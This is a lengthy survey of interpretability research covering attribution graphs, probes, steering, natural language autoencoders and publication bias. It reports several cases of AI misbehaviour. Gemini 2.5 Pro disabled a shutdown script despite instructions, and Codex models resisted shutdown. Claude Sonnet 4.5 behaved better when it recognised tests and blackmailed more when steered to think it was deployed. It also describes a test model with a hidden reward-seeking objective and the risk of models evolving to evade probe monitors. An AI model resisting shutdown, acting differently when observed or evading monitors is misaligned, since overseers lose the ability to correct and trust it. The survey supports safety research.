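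A baseline that takes even less work is to guess the mechanism from the model's behaviour. In August 2025, Neel Nanda and Jack Lindsey wrote in the joint report that it was an open question whether a language model could guess the main steps of a task. They also proposed measuring how long researchers take to find a correct explanation with different tools. That would show whether graphs save any work, which the capital-city experiments were not designed to test.

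### Follow-up work by late 2026

OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, has worked on the method's largest gap by releasing a version of circuit tracing that covers attention, including why a head reads from a particular position. Neuronpedia featured it in 2026 along with Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders. The fellows' library also gained support for transcoders trained by researchers at Meta, and Neuronpedia listed a project by Michael Kenney to find recurring patterns in attribution graphs. These releases show that people were still maintaining and extending the method, but not how many were using it.

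The method became less prominent at Anthropic. In August 2025 the team published a short note on how a persona changes Claude's answers. A longer paper that October described geometric structure in how a model counts, the kind of structure that transcoders can break up. In May 2026 the company introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn activations directly into English descriptions (The Machine Herald, *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text*, 2026). Subhash Kantamneni, who had led the test of SAE probes on 113 datasets, was a lead author of the autoencoder work.

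Anthropic's "workspace" paper followed on 6 July. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents evidence that models keep a small set of concepts ready to put into words and use them for reasoning. Its main tool is the Jacobian lens, which estimates what an activation would tend to make the model say, now or later in the text. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes in the activations affect the final layer and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. An activation h then gives the word scores

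softmax(W_U · norm(J h)),

where norm rescales the vector and W_U is the matrix that the model itself uses to convert its final activations into scores for words.

The lens is mathematically close to circuit tracing, since both measure how small changes spread through the model. But the attribution graphs that circuit tracing produces follow these effects between features on one prompt, while the lens averages them over many prompts and needs no learned features. The lens can therefore show that a concept is present, but not which earlier steps produced it. The basic version also detects only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the model's layers are mostly noise.

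The researchers tried the lens on the model that Marks and others had built for their auditing game. The model's hidden objective is to get high scores from the systems that grade its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 even on unrelated questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a comparison model without the objective. The logit lens, an older and simpler method that applies W_U directly to earlier layers, found neither word. However, the researchers knew in advance which words to look for.

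Anthropic has not said it is abandoning attribution graphs, and a year or so of work with other tools is too short a time to conclude that it has. Fudan's work on attention and the newer transcoders from Google DeepMind and Meta suggest that the method is spreading beyond Anthropic, which popularized it.

### Why few people joined

Attribution graphs attracted many users, but research on them does not appear to have become crowded. People had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by August 2025, about 100 a day since the public release, though one person could have made dozens of them. Far fewer people seem to have written papers using the graphs. Of the more than 40 papers and posts that the Shallow Review listed under sparse coding for 2025, only four have "circuit" or "transcoder" in their titles, and one of those is Anthropic's own. Searching by title misses some relevant work,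 and the list covers only the first nine months or so after the method appeared.

Computing cost is part of the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT on one H100 GPU would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the smaller model would cost about $420 and the larger one $7,700, not counting failed runs. A newcomer in 2023 could train a small SAE in under an hour. Memory is another obstacle because the number of decoders in a CLT grows with the square of the number of layers.

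But someone who only wants to analyse graphs can avoid nearly all of this cost by using ready-made transcoders. The website requires no programming, and from August 2025 it also let users change features and see the effect (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). Cost is therefore a bigger barrier to extending the method to new models than to using it.

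Access to large models is probably a more serious limit. The most striking results come from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights Anthropic has not released, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiments or look for new mechanisms in it. They have to work with smaller open models, which may not do anything as interesting.

Reading the graphs also takes skill and patience. Even after pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and no automatic method that Ameisen and colleagues tried grouped the features well enough. They also misread some features involved in two-digit addition. They had used ordinary text examples to identify one as a feature for any sum ending in 5, but checking it against all 10,000 possible sums showed that it was for adding a 6 and a 9.

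## The return to probes, steering and task-driven work

By 2025, linear probes were coming back into favour after years of criticism. A linear probe is a much older tool than an attribution graph and needs only one direction, whereas an attribution graph depends on millions of learned features.

### The rise, decline and revival of linear probing

For an activation vector h, a linear probe computes

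p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the direction w and the offset b until p is close to 1 for examples that have the chosen property and close to 0 for the rest.

Language researchers popularised probing from about 2015. They trained probes to find out whether a layer's activations contained information such as a word's grammatical category or a sentence's length. According to Barez and colleagues, this work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information in models' activations.

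But the catalogue was hard to interpret. A model might encode sentence length in its activations as a by-product of tracking word positions, without ever using it to choose a word. A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself, and its accuracy then reflects the probe more than the model. Researchers responded with two kinds of test.

- Control tasks: give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same probe to predict the labels. If it does almost as well on these as on real ones, it is probably just memorising words.
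- Amnesic probing: remove the information and see whether the model's predictions change. For a single direction w of length 1, the edited activation is h′ = h − (w · h)w, and a probe along w can no longer read anything from it. If the predictions stay the same, the model was probably not relying on that direction.

The conference counts don't count probing papers separately, so it is unclear how far work on probing fell after 2019. Its reputation seems to have declined more than its use, since probes were still common in the papers researchers named when Mosbach and colleagues asked them about influential work in 2024.

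Probes returned as monitors, which check a model for signs of trouble while it is in use. It hardly matters whether the model uses the information a monitoring probe detects, as long as the probe detects harmful requests reliably, including ones unlike its training examples. Google DeepMind's probes did so almost perfectly in the March 2025 tests. Probes also add very little computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. In a model with 8 billion parameters and activations of 4,096 numbers, processing one token takes roughly 8 billion multiplications. The probe adds 4,096, about two million times fewer, whereas a second language model reading every conversation could require as much computation as the first.

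At an ICML workshop in 2025, Alex McKenzie gave a talk on using probes to detect high-stakes conversations. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the strategy its interpretability team published that December, recommends probes as monitors that need little compute. Neither source shows how many companies run them. The old concern that a probe may not detect what it is meant to detect also remains. The team warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions of lying, so it would score very well on a benchmark but be useless against real deception.

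### Steering and the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The simplest way to steer a model is to run it on two prompts that differ in one property and take the difference v between their activations. Researchers then replace an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength and a negative α suppresses the property. Steering avoids the main criticism of probing, that a probe can detect information the model doesn't use, because a vector that changes the model's behaviour affects its computation.

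Steering's main problem has been competition from methods that don't require examining the model's internals. On the 2025 benchmark where SAEs steered poorly, prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods in general, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026).

Those alternatives were weak in the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but largely because it had become better at recognising tests. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a vector for this "evaluation awareness", the rate rose to about 8%. More realistic tests would have been hard to write because the model could recognise text by other language models, which ruled out most quick ways of producing them. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs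 did not beat it.

The 8% is an imperfect measure of how the model would behave if it treated its situation as unobserved. The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, and subtracting that could have caused some of what the researchers saw. Google DeepMind's team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic strategy

Google DeepMind's team used this audit as the main example of its new strategy. Over the previous year, it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to "pragmatic interpretability", which starts from a concrete problem and tries the simplest methods first. Its priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to turn out well, and it wants its research to be useful within about ten years.

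Researchers changed direction partly because models had become more interesting to study. Models showed hints of scheming and evaluation awareness, which researchers had long discussed but could hardly observe before 2025. Researchers were also disappointed with the ambitious programme. SAEs left reconstruction errors that showed no sign of going away, and models often compensated when researchers disabled a component, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do. Most existing techniques also worked poorly on models that reason at length and use tools.

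Under the new strategy, each project needs a distant goal and a proxy task, a test on today's models that shows whether the work is getting closer to the goal. For evaluation awareness, the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when someone tests them, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would change researchers' minds about their progress. Projects driven by curiosity can start without a proxy task, but the team tries to judge within two weeks whether a direction is working, and then looks for a task to check the findings.

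The team's own SAE research is its best evidence for proxy tasks. In the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the team learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable, because nobody knew what a slightly smaller reconstruction error meant. It learned much more from practical tasks. The team also mentions an exception to its general conclusion about probing. SAEs seemed to make better detectors of personal information, although they did worse on English-only data.

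The preference for simple methods rests partly on a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and learned that the machine would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Another organisation, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted with the clearer instructions, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

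Nobody examined Gemini's internals in that study. The team accepts that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and doesn't think the name matters.

The Sonnet 4.5 audit is better evidence for simple methods than for proxy tasks. Lindsey's team began by wondering what would happen if it steered the model towards believing that it was in real use, rather than by choosing a task. It found that the steered model blackmailed people more often in tests. Lindsey told Google DeepMind's team that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. Google DeepMind's team reports this disagreement and attributes the success of Lindsey's five-person group to good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

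The team argued that one more researcher would probably do more good on pragmatic projects, but it did not call for ambitious work to stop. It also found it "pretty hard to tell" whether reverse engineering was overcrowded.

### The dispute over complete understanding

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott had made a much harsher case seven months earlier, in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubted that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a large model, whose weights fill terabytes, to a paragraph a person could grasp. If that were possible, they argued, the model could probably be far smaller. A summary would also omit unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

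Hendrycks and Hiscott also pointed to the field's record, citing a 2023 study in which researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task. The resulting explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. They preferred representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining the individual parts.

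The argument from compression is a strong reason to doubt that everything a model does has a short explanation, but a weaker reason to doubt that we can explain one behaviour, such as how Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their list of failures also includes saliency maps, the method Olah wanted to distinguish from mechanistic interpretability. Their practical advice is closer to Google DeepMind's than their rhetoric suggests, because representation engineering relies heavily on probing and steering.

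Potts (2025) responds to several such doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people built, and that biologists have not given up on understanding living things. Potts also credits interpretability with improving models, for example through the discovery of induction heads, which led to better versions of an architecture that competes with the transformer.

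On safety, however, Potts conceded that there was no success story yet. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had used circuits or activations to detect or fix the problem. The Sonnet 4.5 audit, published the following month, comes fairly close to being such a success story, although it relied on a simple vector rather than the detailed mechanisms that ambitious researchers hope to find.

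Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, defended the ambitious programme a few days after Google DeepMind's announcement in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a statement of personal views. Gao compared pragmatic methods to debugging software by printing values one at a time, and full understanding to using a proper debugger. Gao also argued that a safety method is more likely to keep working on future models if people know why it works on current ones.

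Gao disagreed that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can measure whether a circuit is enough to reproduce a behaviour, and Gao thought they were making progress. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification used 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels. OpenAI's newer approach explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but in models that OpenAI had trained from scratch to have few connections, so part of the gain comes from studying a simpler network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also points out that different circuits can produce equivalent outputs, so finding one that works doesn't show that it is the model's unique mechanism.

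Commenters on Gao's post raised the main points of disagreement. One argued that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for partial understanding has more or less become pragmatic. Another replied that pragmatic methods are limited, because developers who keep selecting models that score well on a probe will eventually favour models that evade it, whereas deeper understanding might hold up better under that selection. This reply depends on ambitious work succeeding in time, and the commenter thought "promising" should mean that an approach could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

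In 2026, the blogger yogesh raised a further objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, arguing that the field judges work by two standards, understanding and improvement on a chosen metric, and that the second tends to replace the first. Interpretability researchers spend extra effort working with a model's internals but have to beat competitors who don't. The projects that survive are then the ones that beat the baseline, whether or not they improved understanding of the model.

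Google DeepMind had partly anticipated this. A proxy task can test understanding, for instance by asking researchers to discover a model's hidden goal or to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. Tasks and understanding therefore don't have to conflict. But some knowledge has no obvious test when researchers first acquire it, and a two-week limit probably works against projects seeking such knowledge.

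### What research groups were doing by late 2026

The large groups did not all move in the same direction. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 three weeks after announcing the pragmatic strategy. Anthropic combined audits of new models with basic research. Its June 2026 update included work by its fellows on SAEs that average activations over a whole conversation turn. Goodfire works on parameter decomposition and also wants to use interpretability to steer how models learn, which it calls intentional design. OpenAI continued the ambitious approach with its sparse models, though Barez and colleagues still judged in November 2026 that such work had produced results mainly in small, controlled settings.

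It is hard to name a group that became pragmatic because of Google DeepMind, since many people had reached similar views earlier. Lindsey's team was already working on audits. Orgad and colleagues, most of them at universities, drew partly on a workshop about "actionable" interpretability held in July 2025, five months before Google DeepMind's strategy appeared. They want researchers to judge interpretability by the decisions it makes possible outside the field, and to compare new methods with prompting and fine-tuning. Even at that workshop, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. Like Google DeepMind, Orgad and colleagues defend exploratory work and do not expect every project to be useful immediately.

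By 2026 the dispute was prominent enough that Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed that year's mechanistic interpretability workshop around it. The call for papers in *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) still invited submissions on every aspect of the field, including theory.

### Describing activations in words

Some researchers wanted to avoid choosing between the two camps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, proposed training AI assistants to understand a model and answer people's questions about it. The assistants might need to understand the model almost completely, but their users would not. An early example predicts a model's behaviour from its activations, but has to pass the information through a short list of concepts that people can inspect.

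The best-known method of this general kind is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA). Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described how it works. One language model, the verbaliser V, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English. Another, the reconstructor R, sees only that text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

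‖h − R(V(h))‖².

Both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser initially produces nonsense, so the researchers first teach it to summarise the text that led to each activation. After this stage, the two models together explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raises the figure to 60–80%.

The researchers tested NLAs on the model with a hidden objective from the 2025 auditing game. AI agents with an NLA could find the root cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, when the agents could search only the first stage of the training data, which contained the incriminating documents, search alone worked well and adding the NLA did not help. The results also depended on the layer, as the output of NLAs at a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but never the objective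 behind them.

NLAs also detected signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned any suspicion. The measure rose when the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test and fell when they steered it away. But they warn that the numbers are only useful for comparisons, since nobody can observe what the model believes.

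A more basic weakness is that the training objective does not require the descriptions to be true. NLAs sometimes invent details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only a dynasty. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of false claims does not fall with training. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation. Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, found that the right activation could be identified from its description among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that linear probes classified the same activations better. A company that already knows what it wants to detect still has good reason to start with a probe.

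The idea is a little older than Anthropic's paper. By 2024 researchers were inserting activations into prompts and asking a model to describe them, and others then trained models to answer questions about activations. Anthropic added a way to train on activations without knowing the right answers. It also released free code and ready-made NLAs for popular open models, so newcomers had public tools from the first day.

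From August to November 2026, at least six papers extended, criticised or competed with natural language autoencoders (NLAs). *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a model to describe SAE features, while *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers a rival method for reading concepts that take several tokens to express. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies NLAs to differences between activations, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) criticises them. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether NLAs can reveal information a model has but doesn't report, such as the native language of someone writing in English.

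Six papers are too few to call the direction crowded, though there are surely others. The training required may also slow its growth. In that last study, the standard NLA for a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 500 rounds, with 256 activations per round and eight descriptions of each, or about a million descriptions in total. Many university groups could still do this, but it is far more work than training a probe.

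### Whether pragmatic work is becoming crowded

Pragmatic interpretability is a way of choosing projects, and the projects don't share a method. Crowding therefore can't be tracked by counting new designs, as it can for SAEs, and is more likely to appear around particular tasks. In December 2025, Google DeepMind still considered task-driven work neglected overall. The Shallow Review's headcounts for that year are consistent with this but too rough to confirm it.

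Some tasks were already attracting a lot of attention. Google DeepMind noted that when a finding goes viral, many people have the same idea for a follow-up. Its example was the discovery that training a model on narrow bad behaviour can make it misbehave generally. Google DeepMind was still excited about using SAEs to look for evidence of scheming but called this "not very neglected".

Repeated use of the model with the hidden objective may be an early sign of the same problem. By July 2026, Anthropic had used the model to test human teams, AI agents, NLAs and the Jacobian lens. Sharing a test model makes methods easier to compare, but researchers who keep improving their tools on one artificial model with a known objective may end up with tools that are mainly good at finding that objective.

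## Negative results that are never published

Counts of papers leave out failed projects that nobody wrote up. In 1979 Robert Rosenthal called this the "file drawer" problem, after the place where unwanted results end up. Because of it, the published record overstates what works, and people repeat failures they couldn't have known about. Lee (2026) points out in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* that a researcher who loses a race to publish can at least read the winning paper, while someone who repeats an abandoned project has no paper to read.

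An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose twenty teams test the same new way of detecting lies from a model's activations. The idea doesn't work, but each team has a 10% chance of getting a good-looking result by luck. Two teams do, and only those two publish. A newcomer therefore sees two attempts and two successes. If there had been only two attempts, the chance of both succeeding by luck would have been 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the newcomer has good reason to be impressed. With twenty attempts, the chance of at least two lucky successes is

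1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 61%.

Two papers that report successes can both be honest and still mislead readers if eighteen other attempts failed and were never published. If each attempt took one person three months, the failures took four and a half years of work, and the next person to read the papers will probably spend another three months trying the same thing. Even a partial record could prevent this. If six of the researchers who failed had each posted a short note, that reader would have seen two successes in eight attempts.

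### Measured rates in other sciences

To measure directly how often negative results go unpublished, researchers need a list of studies made before anyone knew the results. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) used such a list from a US programme that runs survey experiments on representative samples of adults. Researchers must submit a proposal that passes peer review, so the programme had a record of all 221 studies. About half were published. According to EASE's *Publication bias in social sciences* (2014), a summary for science editors, the rate was about 60% for strong results and 20% for null results, which showed no effect.

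Most unpublished null results never reached a journal. Lee reports that authors never wrote up roughly two-thirds of null results, and Franco and colleagues found that strong results were 60 percentage points more likely to be written up. These figures imply that about 60% of the null results that were written up were published, compared with about 65% of the strong ones. The similar rates don't prove that journals were fair, because authors may have written up only their best null results. But they fit the explanation quoted in BITSS's *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, that authors failed to publish mainly because they thought null results were uninteresting.

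Medicine has similar figures. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98% of positive antidepressant trials were published, but only 48% of negative ones.

A second design compares ordinary papers with preregistered studies and registered reports. In preregistration, researchers file their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. *Preregistration in practice* collects three such comparisons from psychology, and *Study preregistration* adds one from parapsychology, the study of supposed abilities such as telepathy. The table shows the share of positive results.

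| Comparison | Planned in advance | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, Schäfer and Schwarz | 64% | 79% |
| Psychology, Scheel and others (registered reports only) | 44% | 96% |
| Psychology, Toth and others | 48% | 66% |
| Parapsychology | 16% | 47% |

The parapsychology figures are the closest real counterpart to the invented example, since the effects may not exist at all, yet nearly half of the hypotheses in ordinary papers came out significant. The gaps in the table reflect more than unpublished negative results. Committing to a plan also stops researchers from adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result, and they may choose registered reports for their riskier ideas. The largest gap comes from comparing 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary papers.

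The closest case to interpretability comes from another part of machine learning. Lee describes a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations for fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% reported beating standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on a weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when their method does worse. However, they had no list of unpublished attempts and inferred this from how implausible the published record looks.

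None of these rates applies directly to interpretability. A drug trial has one main question and an end date, whereas an interpretability researcher may try ten things in a week and change the question twice, so it is often unclear what would count as one negative result. Interpretability researchers can also post on a forum without asking an editor, so they should leave fewer negative results unpublished. But a two-week experiment is much easier to abandon than a trial with hundreds of patients, and no regulator or funder keeps a list of such experiments. The true rate could be better or worse than 20%.

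### Evidence from interpretability

No one seems to have measured how often negative results in this field go unpublished. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues argue at length in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) that interpretability researchers should record their negative results, but they do not estimate how many are never published. The direct evidence consists of remarks and individual cases.

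When Kantamneni and colleagues reviewed earlier work for their test of SAE probes, they found "surprisingly few negative results" on whether SAEs help with practical tasks. They knew of only two, both from 2024, although dozens of SAE papers had appeared by then. Perhaps hardly anyone had run such tests, or perhaps people had run them, found that SAEs did worse than the baseline, and not published the results.

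Tan's essay from December 2024 shows that the second was happening, at least to some extent. Tan heard about a method for building circuits out of SAE features, became convinced that it would "finally" make language models understandable from end to end, and committed fully to the "SAE bandwagon". Tan built a visualisation tool at a hackathon, then worked with Jacob Drori on adding transcoders to the method during the training phase of a MATS fellowship. The results were mediocre, and Tan mainly concluded that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits. Tan also looked for the circuit that makes the small model Gemma 2B refuse requests and found little of interest. After six months Tan left for work based mostly on experiments on models' behaviour.

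Tan reports one of these negative results in a footnote. SAEs trained on the base model, the version before chat training, revealed no interesting features for refusal. By the time Tan wrote this, other researchers had independently found that such SAEs miss the refusal direction. This unplanned repetition usefully confirmed the result.

The essay also shows how hard such reports are to use. Tan blamed the state of the field, but also a lack of mentorship, poor self-management, "mediocre research taste" and, above all, low motivation for this kind of work, so a reader cannot tell how much of the failure was due to SAEs. Tan wrote at a time of general optimism about interpretability and felt conflicted about leaving. Three months later, Google DeepMind's team cut back its own SAE research for partly similar reasons.

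Large laboratories also have unpublished negative results, and they sometimes release them informally. In April 2024 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a set of short write-ups that "didn't yet meet our bar for a paper", including replications and negative results. In one, the team wanted to test SAEs on models whose algorithm it already knew. It used Tracr, which turns a written program into a transformer, and tried to compress the resulting models so that their features would overlap. The team ran into so many difficulties that it came to suspect compression might be very hard without changing the algorithm. It also found the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* too simple to stand in for a language model. These results could save another researcher a month of work, but they would probably never have become a paper.

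Other negative verdicts are published where readers of the original paper are unlikely to find them. In June 2022, Anthropic published its softmax linear unit, an attempt to make neurons easier to interpret. Twenty-two months later, in a note about a new working group, Anthropic wrote that this "wasn't the right approach" to the problem. It did so in half a sentence and gave no reason.

Lists of research agendas do not make up for these missing results. The 2023 Shallow Review was meant to help people keep track of what others had abandoned and why, but Gavin included an agenda only if at least one person had recently been working on it, so the review leaves out abandoned ones. Gavin also did not look for secret work, and noted that some of Apollo's interpretability research was private. By Gavin's account, the active agendas in AI safety had changed completely in five years.

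A negative result can also be reported as a positive one. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated system that checks interpretability research by running its code. In one attempt to replicate the circuit for indirect object identification, the write-up concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the circuit, although the measured circuit performance was −4.2%. A survey that relied on the write-up's conclusion would count this replication as a success.

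### Why failures stay private

Researchers get little credit for a failure. In 2024 ICML said its main track emphasised "original research and novel results", and a failed attempt to use a known method rarely counts as either. It is unclear how much reviewers are to blame. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) finds reluctance among both authors and reviewers, and notes that authors who hold back negative results may just be responding to what editors want. The survey experiments suggest that authors' own decisions not to write up their results matter most.

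Whether researchers write up a negative result depends partly on time. MATS had 98 fellows in the summer of 2025, and its final symposium was on 22 August, the same day as the submission deadline for that year's main mechanistic interpretability workshop. A fellow whose project failed in July had a few weeks to either write up the failure or find something that worked. With a job or PhD application coming next, most people would probably look for something that worked.

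Failures are also hard to interpret. Lee distinguishes a flawed test from a sound test with a negative result, and acknowledges that often nobody can tell which occurred. A student who finds no refusal circuit may have picked the wrong layer, or there may be no clean circuit to find. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* argues that a failed project provides almost no evidence unless readers believe its authors were competent.

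This is a little too pessimistic, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a method has an even chance of being good. An expert team would fail with a good method 10% of the time and with a bad one 90% of the time, so its failure lowers the chance that the method is good from 50% to 10%. A beginner fails 60% of the time even with a good method, and 90% with a bad one. One beginner's failure lowers the chance only to 40%. But five beginners who fail independently lower it to

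0.6⁵ / (0.6⁵ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 12%,

almost as far as the expert team does. Weak evidence is therefore worth collecting, provided that the beginners did not all make the same mistake. They sometimes do. Several early reports that SAEs were bad at steering had a shared cause, which was that researchers chose the wrong features.

Reporting that someone else's result failed is even more awkward. In *zroe1's Shortform*, a student wrote that a well-received AI safety paper had turned out to be "mostly false" and looked good only because of a very specific evaluation. When a commenter asked which paper it was, the student declined to say because they weren't comfortable naming it, so nobody can check the claim, and people may still be building on the paper.

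Secrecy is the last obstacle to publishing negative results. Some researchers have worried that explaining how models work will help companies build stronger ones. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* says publication is clearly good unless it advances capabilities more than alignment, which is often hard to predict. This concern is a better reason to withhold successes than failures, but a company's failures also reveal what it has been trying to do. According to *Quick thoughts*, any dangerous topics that people left out of an otherwise complete public registry would be obvious gaps.

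### Remedies and the evidence for them

Informal updates have the best evidence in their favour. For example, Anthropic proposed "ghost grads", a trick for reviving dead SAE entries, in January 2024. That April, Google DeepMind's team reported disappointing results with it, and Anthropic wrote that it was using neither ghost grads nor the older method, because fewer than 1% of its entries were dead at the end of training. Anyone who followed both teams could learn within about three months that the trick wasn't worth using, which is less time than most conferences take to review a paper.

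This worked between two well-staffed groups that read each other's pages. People outside those groups may never see such results. Lan and colleagues say useful criticism and small negative findings are buried in forum comments, social media threads, chat servers and private messages, some of which could be deleted. They propose a single platform where researchers could post failed or partial experiments, get credit for them and continue one another's work. The platform had no users when they wrote. It depends on researchers joining, and they hope to test interest with surveys and workshops.

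A few researchers publish their failures. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)*, BorisTheBrave (2025) listed projects from a sabbatical that had not worked out. Even this list includes only projects that "still have something to say".

Workshops have become more welcoming to negative results. The call for papers for ICML's 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability invited "rigorous negative results", although reviewers would still judge submissions partly on originality and novelty. Two of the workshop's five prizes went to papers that tested or questioned the field's methods, so criticism could do well there. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025), the organisers of that year's NeurIPS workshop went further by welcoming replications, critiques and inconclusive work, and by saying they would reject papers that played down significant limitations.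 Neither source reports how many negative results the workshops received, so it is unclear whether the invitations changed anyone's behaviour.

Venues for negative results in machine learning as a whole have a mixed record. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl et al., 2024) cites the NeurIPS workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better!" as a good example, but reports that a dedicated publication for negative results had seen little activity in recent years. Such venues do not help much if researchers expect no reward for publishing in them.

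Replication has gained more support. NeurIPS organisers announced that a challenge to reproduce machine learning papers, which began in 2018, would be an official track of their December 2026 conference. According to *MLRC 2026*, failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations, and each paper must first pass review at a journal, so its authors get a publication that counts. In AI safety, zroe1 estimated that a junior researcher could check a paper in 10–25 hours, and that a small team could check most of the important ones for about $200,000 a year. One commenter offered to donate money, probably at least $100,000, to an organisation that did this.

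*Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* describes how a replication team should work. The team would rebuild each experiment from the paper's description, then look for weak baselines or effects that occur in only one model. The author expects most papers to hold up with minor problems, and accepts that a failed replication is as open to doubt as the original. A commenter doubted that replications would save much effort and asked for a safety paper from the past five years where an early one would have. The author offered one older example, in which the original researchers had themselves admitted that parts of their write-up were misleading. Good examples may be scarce because they are hard to find without replications, but for now the benefit is mostly hypothetical.

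Further checking clearly helped in one interpretability case. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting accounts of how a small network learns operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. A third paper, which appeared in 2025, two years after the first, found that both were partly right and had seemed to conflict because they used different methods.

Preregistration has the strongest record of any remedy in other fields, but in mechanistic interpretability its record is the weakest. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) recommends registered reports for machine learning, partly because repeating unpublished experiments wastes expensive computing time. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* had earlier proposed a similar process in which reviewers don't see the results, but acknowledged that there were too few good reviewers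 to use it for every paper. *Quick thoughts* decided against a registry for AI safety because writing up failures might take more effort than the registry was worth. It preferred less demanding measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public encouragement from well-known researchers.

Researchers may overestimate how much publishing a null result would harm their reputation. *The benefits of sharing null results* reports a survey of researchers across the sciences, including 1,228 who had recently had a null-result paper accepted by a journal. Of these, 72% said that publishing it had benefited them in some way, while 20% had concerns, mostly about their reputation or career. Researchers whose papers were rejected might have answered less positively.

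### A study that could measure the rate

*Extent of publication bias in different categories of research cohorts* describes several ways to follow studies to publication. An "abstract cohort" starts from work presented at a conference. Someone could do this for interpretability now by checking what became of the 93 papers accepted at the 2024 workshop. But those papers had already been written up, and the survey experiments suggest that most null results are lost before that point.

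An "inception cohort" follows projects from their start, which makes it much more informative. A study could conveniently draw one from a fellowship such as MATS, whose fellows write research plans partway through the programme.

1. Collect the plans for every interpretability project from several past cohorts, with the fellows' permission.
2. Have two people who don't know the outcomes record each project's main question and what would count as a negative answer.
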